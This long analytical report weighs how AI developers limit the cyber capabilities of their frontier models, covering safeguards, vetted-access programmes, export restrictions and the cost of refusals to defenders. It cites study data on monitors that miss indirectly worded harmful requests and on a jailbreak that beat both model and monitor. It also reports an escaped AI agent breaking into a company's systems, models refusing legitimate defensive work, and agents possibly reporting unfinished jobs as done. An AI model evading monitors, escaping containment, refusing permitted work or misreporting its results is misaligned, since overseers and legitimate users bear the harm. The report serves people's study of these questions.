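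The argument was weaker by November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. If Fable 5.2 follows the September rule, it could find flaws for any customer that Anthropic would have treated as high-risk in July.

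In early testing on Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as robust. A developer can reduce blocks by narrowing the safety margin, which lets more attacks through, or by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, without necessarily letting more attacks through. Blocks fall either way, so Anthropic's claim depends on how well the new safeguards withstand attacks. The system still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses.

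Anthropic also shares its stronger model, Mythos 5.2, without removing the model's limits for everyone. Enterprise customers it hasn't vetted can use the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they've been fixed. This restricts what those customers can do with the model.

OpenAI also restricts some capabilities. Shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company would release the model broadly but reserve its strongest cyber functions for a limited group of testers. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). So when either company argues for general release,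 it means releasing a model to everyone while most customers are not supposed to have access to its most dangerous abilities.

### Whether the layers fail separately

Layered safeguards work best if each layer misses different attacks. Suppose a model's refusals, a classifier and a later review each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

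Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this assumption in September. He took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and wrote three versions of each, with the same purpose stated more or less plainly. He gave each version eight times to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect ones at least once. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. Two automated graders agreed that it had given a harmful answer to 86% of these, so the softer versions were not simply milder questions.

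Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. If monitors and refusals failed independently, a monitor would catch the same share of the requests Gemma answered as of those it refused, but none of the seven did.

| Monitor | What it reads | Caught, of indirect requests Gemma refused | Caught, of indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
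|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The request | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | The request | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | The request | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 | The request | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Attention probe | Gemma's internal state | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's internal state | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | Gemma's internal state | 67% | 21% | 270 |

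Two of these results bear directly on the companies' systems. OpenAI says its slower monitor is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it has published. Of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard did best on indirect requests, with only a small gap between those Gemma refused and those it answered. But at the middle level of explicitness, it caught 78% of the requests Gemma refused and 39% of those it answered. Anthropic's first check is a probe, and according to research that Karne cites, Google has developed probes for its Gemini models too. All three monitors that, like probes, read Gemma's internal state caught about three times as many refused requests as answered ones.

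Adding a second monitor helped less than one might expect. If the mistakes of gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard had been unrelated, only about 79 of the 344 requests would have gotten past both, but every pair in the study let through at least 108. Even the best pair's result overstates the gain, because two monitors also produce more false positives than one. When Karne held the combined false positive rate to 1%, no pair that flagged a request if either monitor did was better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. With 10% of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, the four monitors that read the request still missed more than a third of the 344 on average.

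His explanation is that the models all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. He tested this in Qwen3Guard by altering its internal state as if a request had been blunter, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the requests Gemma had answered, up from 26%. This is good evidence of a shared weakness, although he tried this on only one monitor.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied to the paper directly, but both could object that their systems differ from the ones Karne tested. His text monitors checked only the request, while the companies' also check the model's answer. A vague question can lead to a very explicit answer, so a monitor that checks the answer has a much better chance of catching the harm. He tested single English requests about many kinds of harm, and his version of gpt-oss-safeguard followed a general safety policy, not OpenAI's detailed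 list of cyber threats. Anthropic also trains its classifiers on disguised attacks, which is close to the remedy Karne proposes. When he retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, it caught 89% of the indirect requests Gemma answered, up from 24%. But it also wrongly flagged about 9% of a set of harmless questions containing violent words, up from 0.4%.

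OpenAI has also published some evidence of one layer stopping what another misses, though it comes from biology. In sustained attacks on GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, experts got past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI says the reasoning monitor caught the jailbreaks that mattered. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an external evaluation, describes a test in which an early version of the model rarely refused dangerous requests with the classifiers switched off, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then repaired the model's refusals as well.

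The SecureBio result shows that a classifier can make up for a model whose refusal training has gone wrong. The GPT-5.5 biology test is more relevant to a skilled attacker who tries to deceive both the model and the classifier at once. However, the nearest equivalent test in cybersecurity had the opposite result. AISI found a universal jailbreak that defeated both the model and the monitor, getting harmful answers from GPT-5.5 to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

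Anthropic's published figures don't settle the matter for Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful cyber examples in a test. Karne objects that such tests give a monitor full credit for catching requests that the model would have refused anyway. That objection loses its force for the examples in this test, because the classifiers caught nearly all of them. It is unclear how many of those examples were disguised well enough for the model itself to answer them.

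Account review depends partly on the same monitors. OpenAI escalates an account when its monitoring systems have recorded enough risk, so an attacker whose requests all look innocent may never reach the threshold. The company also investigates using threat intelligence, which is information about known hacking groups and their methods. These investigations can start with evidence from outside the conversation, such as traces left on a victim's network, so they are less likely to miss the same attacks as the classifiers. However, they are slower and usually begin only after someone has been hacked.

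## The case for limiting the strongest models to vetted users

Anthropic argued against general release until a week before it put Fable 5 on sale. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, said that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, and that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them.

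Supporters of restricted access think Anthropic was right on June 2. They argue that if people can eventually get past any safeguard on a public model, developers should give the most dangerous abilities only to users they can identify and hold to account. They can consider classifiers useful and still object that a classifier works only from the conversation, which can't establish who is asking or why.

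Bans are also more effective when the developer knows who the customer is. A security firm that loses its verified status can't easily return under a different name, even if it is in a country where the developer could never get it prosecuted.

### Vetting people or excluding countries

This argument supports two policies that treat foreign users very differently. *Vetting* can apply the same checks everywhere, so a tester in Nairobi can qualify on the same terms as one in Denver. Under *exclusion*, a government or developer turns people away because of their citizenship, location or employer's ownership, even if they have good reasons for wanting the model. The June order was an exclusion. A developer can also combine the two by vetting applicants only from approved countries.

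### The national-security argument for exclusion

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made the case on June 11, the day before the order, in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). He argued that light regulation at home has never obliged the United States to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers. He called Mythos a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become. He wants American companies to supply "trusted partners abroad" but not to help China build capabilities that threaten American security.

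Feith's testimony was mostly about chips. He argued that a Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia or Virginia gets most of the strategic benefit, even though the chip never enters China. The same is true of a company that rents access to a hosted model.

The strongest argument for excluding Chinese customers, rather than vetting them one by one, comes from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. He said in June, while discussing chips, that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). An engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could give her real name and an honest purpose, and Beijing could still order her employer to hand over its access or its findings. An identity check couldn't reveal that in advance.

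Hostile developers could also use an account for *distillation*, training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. Cyber safeguards may not detect this, because the questions needn't be about hacking, and closing the account doesn't undo the rival model's training. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), Moolenaar supports a bill to deter the practice, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the day before.

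These arguments justify keeping out companies that answer to hostile governments, but not Canadians, whom the June order kept out. As Harvard Law Review points out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter didn't explain which military intelligence activities the models would make possible. A developer also has to know which users are foreign in order to exclude them, and Anthropic could not establish that in June.

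At the same Senate hearing, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. But Rudd was not one of the four witnesses listed in the Senate Banking Committee's official hearing notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), so Warner was passing on something he had learned elsewhere.

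Twelve days later a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Constantin (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official was describing a red-team exercise, not a breach from outside. Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public accounts don't establish how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with or how far the model got. The confirmed part is serious, but much less than Warner claimed.

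Experts also disagree about how exceptional Mythos 5 was. Anthropic wrote in June that it could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. In a letter to the government that month, more than 100 security specialists said Mythos models were "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good". In August, Warner himself joined four other Democratic senators in criticising the government's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

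### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the levels differed in May. If an ordinary customer asked GPT-5.5 to demonstrate how to exploit a published flaw, it would refuse. It would give a vetted defender the demonstration, but wouldn't help run the exploit against a live system. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI offered to a limited group protecting critical infrastructure.

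OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Vetted users therefore got access to abilities that the public model already had, and that anyone with a good enough jailbreak might also reach.

The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Red also allows authorised attacks and controlled research into new flaws. Adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue, while Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals.

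The tiers differ most on the newest models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model. An independent researcher who has passed every check therefore faces the same restrictions on that model as a newly registered user. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval even within Red, and OpenAI's programming interface accepts requests for it only from approved network addresses.

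Individuals must show government ID and pass a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to explain their security work and how they plan to use the model. Buying a larger contract doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI's main page on the programme lists no nationality requirement, so foreign defenders can join in principle. But OpenAI tells applicants that Daybreak "isn't available in every region", without listing the regions. Qualified defenders in unsupported countries cannot join, though OpenAI says it may add more regions.

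### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Samsung and NATO were reportedly among them (9to5Mac, 2026).

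By then, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. That is strong evidence that restricted access can do a lot of good, although finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws.

Defenders whom Anthropic hasn't picked for Glasswing can apply to its other scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October, the scheme has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, so an individual bug hunter can use Anthropic's strongest model with looser safeguards. OpenAI generally doesn't allow this with its own strongest model.

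| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Newest models with looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defence, including malware analysis and patch checking | Individuals, companies and governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and research into flaws | Businesses and enterprises | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Defence, including confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 |
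| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Mythos 5.2 |

To apply for Defense Access, individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Companies applying give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days.

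Red Team Access requires more proof. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it discovered. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes details of its services and supplies evidence of recent work. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

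Anthropic's page doesn't mention nationality. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and one of the accreditations it recognises, CHECK, is a British government scheme, so foreign defenders evidently can join. The top tier may be an exception, because Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government". A team that tests Germany's power grid would have to prove its authority and describe the work it can't do in the lower tier, knowing that US officials would take part in the decision.

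### Matching credentials to answers

These programmes mostly loosen the safeguards for a whole account or project. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed checking the user's credentials for each answer instead. A classifier would assign the answer to a risk category, such as advanced cybersecurity, and the system would release it only to users with the credential for that category. Everyday answers would need no credential, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

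Wybitul's scheme is partly a response to attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. An ordinary safeguard has to judge each question separately and can't block them all without also blocking students and professionals. Under the scheme, users would need the credential to get any answer in the restricted category, so splitting the task would help an attacker much less.

Wybitul suggests starting with only two levels of access. Anyone could ask about general programming and everyday topics, but users would need a confirmed institutional affiliation to get cybersecurity help beyond what the most basic textbooks cover. If the classifier's result was uncertain, the system would answer the user and log the exchange for review.

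The classifier could be a separate model, but a small one may be too weak to interpret a much larger model's output. Wybitul therefore proposes building the classifier into the large model. During training, a small module inside it would learn only from examples in a risky field, which should give it specialist knowledge. The model should also learn to activate the module whenever an answer needs that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. Researchers had tried the underlying training method, called gradient routing, only on smaller models, so this part of the proposal was theoretical.

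Wybitul leaves open which credentials to accept and where to draw the lines between categories, and acknowledges drawbacks for privacy and equal access. The classifier still determines when a credential is required, so a jailbreak that makes a dangerous answer look ordinary also bypasses the credential check. A penetration tester with genuine credentials can still attack a system without permission. To vet users abroad, somebody would have to decide which foreign institutions can vouch for their members, and the paper doesn't discuss how.

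### Small defenders and stolen accounts

Critics say vetting favours large institutions. The early Glasswing partners named in Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) include Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, though they also include the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their higher tiers almost entirely for organisations. Even a well-qualified individual can be refused. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported that Anthropic had approved them instantly, but OpenAI rejected them after they passed an ID check, and its support staff could do nothing. This is one person's account, but it shows how little an applicant can do about a mistake.

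The developers can reply that they are widening access. Anthropic accepts independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software, and OpenAI is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on Astra. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

The more people a developer admits, the harder it is to keep attackers out. Suppose one vetted organisation in a thousand misuses its access or has an account stolen each year. With 200 organisations, that means one incident every five years on average, but with 200,000 it means about 200 a year. Tiers of access help, because most of the newcomers would have access only for defensive work.

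Vetted accounts attract thieves because they have fewer safeguards. OpenAI now requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key that can't be copied, so a stolen password isn't enough. Anthropic is phasing out API keys, the codes that let software use an account, for Defense Access. It accepts only API keys that expire within seven days until December 15, and no keys after that. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise and developer platforms must also turn access on for specific staff or projects, so one stolen login doesn't necessarily expose the whole company.

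These are good defences against theft, but they do little about a dishonest employee who holds a valid key. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers, but relies on organisations to attest that they carry them out. It also requires most members to let it retain their data, which gives it a chance to spot misuse by insiders. Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI didn't explain in its notice whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

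### Allies on the outside

The June order set off a dispute with allied governments. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let chosen countries or companies bypass the restrictions. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that broader access was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The White House replied that it had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

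Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on July 2 that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, even after the order was lifted. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, after negotiations mentioned in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to reports cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

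Delaying allies' access to the strongest models also leaves Americans less secure, because software made abroad runs in the United States. If a Korean phone maker can't use the best model to look for flaws in its own code, its American customers are left with those flaws too. This weakens the argument that excluding allies was justified because they got access after a few months and the delay kept a dangerous model away from hostile governments.

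## The case that blocking hurts defenders more than attackers

Vetted access helps only the defenders who apply and get accepted. Everyone else who protects computer systems, from a hospital's IT staff to a volunteer who maintains free software, uses the public models and runs into the same blocks as an attacker. Many security practitioners believe these blocks hurt defenders more than attackers.

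Their argument depends on what each side does after a refusal. Defenders usually have to follow an employer's rules about which tools to use, and can't risk losing their accounts. If a model refuses, they do the job more slowly or with a weaker tool. Attackers can try again from a new account or switch to a model without safeguards. Those who live abroad have almost no fear of arrest when they do this, so a block may do little more than delay them.

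The argument holds only if safeguards block a lot of legitimate work and attackers can get similar help elsewhere. The second condition depends largely on the supply of open-weight models.

### Practitioners against the June order

On June 14, two days after the government's order, Katie Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that getting a model to fix a flaw and test the repair is not a bypass of its safeguards, and that Anthropic couldn't take this ability away from attackers without also taking it away from defenders. According to Kahn (2026), she found the technique in Amazon's report easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

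About 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, as Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Moussouris says her colleagues backed the letter without reading Amazon's report, which she takes as a sign of how much they rely on the models. The signatories knew how losing the models would affect them but couldn't judge how dangerous the technique was, which limits what the letter can prove.

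That harm to defenders was probably considerable. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single version of Firefox, according to Scientific American. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. However, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Mozilla's success supports giving defenders strong models, but not necessarily giving everyone unrestricted ones.

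A precedent supports Moussouris's complaint about badly drawn rules. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which CyberScoop describes as a voluntary export-control agreement among the United States and dozens of other countries, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered defenders who report flaws or respond to break-ins. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating it and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. But exempting defenders is closer to vetted access than to dropping the restrictions.

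She returned to the subject on July 2, after the controls had ended, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that Anthropic's new classifier catches routine coding and debugging, which defenders do all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She says attackers who lost Fable carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models, but gives no evidence for this.

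Moussouris also thinks every American developer is now under pressure to make its safeguards too sensitive. A jailbreak had just taken Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for more than two weeks, while a false positive usually does no more than annoy a customer. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

### How often models refuse defenders

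The most detailed public measurement comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect working computer systems from professional testers who attack with the organisers' permission. The models refused 291 of these requests, so every refusal affected a legitimate defender.

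| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |

The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it more difficult to attack. They also refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident. They never refused to help read logs, a task that seldom involves words associated with attacks.

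The researchers counted a request as using attack vocabulary if it contained any of 11 words, such as "exploit". Models refused these requests 2.72 times as often as the rest. The researchers call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they report no test of the same request with and without the words. A request that mentions exploits may well concern a riskier task.

The models seem to refuse a request when it resembles harmful ones as a whole, not just when it contains banned words. The team trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. A defender who asks about an attack can hardly avoid writing a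 request that resembles harmful ones.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign, because attackers often make them falsely. When the team rewrote refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may have come from asking a second time, since the paper reports no test of repeating the requests unchanged.

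The study's most striking result is that models refused 50% of requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation. It is also the least well-supported result, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, of which models refused about five.

The company's plain-language summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way. This advantage disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or mentioned authorisation.

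The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases, and it found them in 12.2% of all responses. The true rate was probably lower, because in a sample of 200 responses the program found refusals in 50%, while human reviewers found them in 35%. The sample can't have been typical, since the program found a much higher refusal rate in it than in the full set, so the check doesn't show how far to lower the overall figure.

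All three models are also old, dating from 2024, and current systems rely much more on separate classifiers. Newer models may respond differently to claims of permission. Mythos 5.1, for example, accepts them fairly readily.

Campbell and colleagues did not test AI agents, but they expect refusals to matter more as companies hand defence over to them. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, whereas an agent may fail and could report the job as finished while the system is still exposed. Operators are also likely to state in an agent's instructions that it has authorisation, and in this study requests that claimed authorisation were refused more often.

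### Identical tasks, different answers

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: collecting login details from a company's cloud storage and deleting the records of having done so. The requests differed only in their introductions, one of which openly stated a malicious purpose. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

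Refusing someone who announces a crime is reasonable, but the version of the request that didn't announce one would have done the same damage. The models also refused to collect users' posts from a website that tries to keep out automated programs, which seems less dangerous than taking a company's login details. So safeguards can block a lesser threat and let a greater one through, and both outcomes are bad for defenders.

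The researchers, most of them from the security company Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. Their framework has five properties. Security experts rated the cloud-storage request as follows:

| Property | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform | Meaningful |
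| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

A developer would turn the ratings into a rule. One strict example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The researchers say this would block many useful defensive requests, and they don't recommend any particular rule. They want each developer to state how much defensive value it is giving up and how much harm that prevents.

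The ratings can also separate tasks that older schemes group together. For example, established catalogues of attack techniques use one category for making a program start automatically, whether on a Windows computer or on network equipment. Irregular's experts gave the Windows request a lower risk rating because ordinary administrators often ask for it and antivirus software would probably notice misuse.

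The framework isn't ready to replace a classifier. People assigned the ratings by hand, sometimes disagreed about them, and did not test whether software could produce them. The framework also covers only one request at a time, so an attacker could divide a harmful project into pieces that each look minor. The UK AI Security Institute, which partly funded the work, has not endorsed its conclusions.

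If models ignored stated intent, users would no longer be penalised for mentioning their authorisation, as Scale's students seem to have been, but genuine testers would also get no benefit from having it. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest combining the framework with vetted access, so that a developer could apply a looser rule to users it has checked.

### Hugging Face turns to a Chinese model

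Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, ran into this problem during an attack in July 2026. An AI agent broke into part of its systems and gained access to some internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but this meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked it.

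Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, on Hugging Face's own servers, which kept the attacker's data and the credentials it referenced inside the company. They finished in hours an analysis that they say usually takes days. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites an assessment that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the company may have lost little capability by switching.

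Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocks. It writes that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. The company's business is built around open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones.

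When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the intruder was an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had escaped containment. The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender while it is responding to an attack. But it doesn't show how human attackers respond to a block, because the intruder wasn't a criminal who had beaten a public model's safeguards or moved to a less restricted model.

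Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told the same outlet that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at an "asymmetric disadvantage" while attackers still have capable models. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, wrote in July that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without issue, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's retests, so by that standard Anthropic had no reason to block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

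### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its blocks, because so few of the requests it screens come from attackers. In an invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 cyber requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
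|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,940 | 949,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 50,940 blocks are correct, or about 2%, so the classifier blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Catching the last ten malicious requests would hardly change this. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 2% would help more, but still only about 5% of blocks would be correct. The result also depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. If one request in ten were malicious, about 69% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct.

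The 5% is invented and unrelated to the similar figure Anthropic gave when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's figure covered sessions on all subjects and included both correct and mistaken blocks.

A classifier can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes. In the example, it does more good than harm if the average malicious request would have caused more than about 50 times as much harm as the average mistaken block. That is easy to believe when a mistaken block delays a programmer by ten minutes and a successful attack could shut down a hospital.

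The practitioners reply that stopping a request often doesn't stop the attack. If nine in ten blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, the classifier effectively stops only 99 malicious requests, and makes about 500 mistaken blocks for each one. The developers can reply that a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model. If that answer is worth four-fifths as much as the original, each mistaken block does only a fifth of the harm, so those 500 do about as much harm as 100 complete blocks.

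However, averages may make the classifier look more effective than it is. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of attacks causes most of the damage, and that the risk is often concentrated among skilled groups who can find or build their own tools. A block is least likely to stop these groups.

### What the developers offer instead

When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so a defender doing routine work may lose little. The fallback is less useful when a job needs the newer model's abilities or when Opus 4.8's safeguards also interfere. Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses the even older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis.

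Anthropic says it knew the false positives would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available. If the company would otherwise have held the model back, defenders are better off with a heavily restricted Fable 5 than with none. Some practitioners also see value in slowing attackers down. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful even though they were unlikely to stop determined groups.

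False positives also seem to have fallen. Some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber-related interventions per session than before, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported a further drop of about 60% for Fable 5.2. The company measured the two reductions differently, so they don't necessarily combine to an 84% drop.

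Part of the drop must also come from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets everyone search source code for flaws. That helps defenders, but it doesn't mean the classifiers have become better at distinguishing defenders from attackers. In October, between the two releases, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the company's public models as blocking "most cyber work".

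For defenders who need more, Anthropic is putting its strongest model inside other companies' security products. A user of such a product might receive a list of suggested repairs, but could not ask the model to write an exploit. These products could reach many small defenders who would never qualify for direct access. They are less useful in an unusual break-in like Hugging Face's, where investigators may need to ask questions that the product's designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

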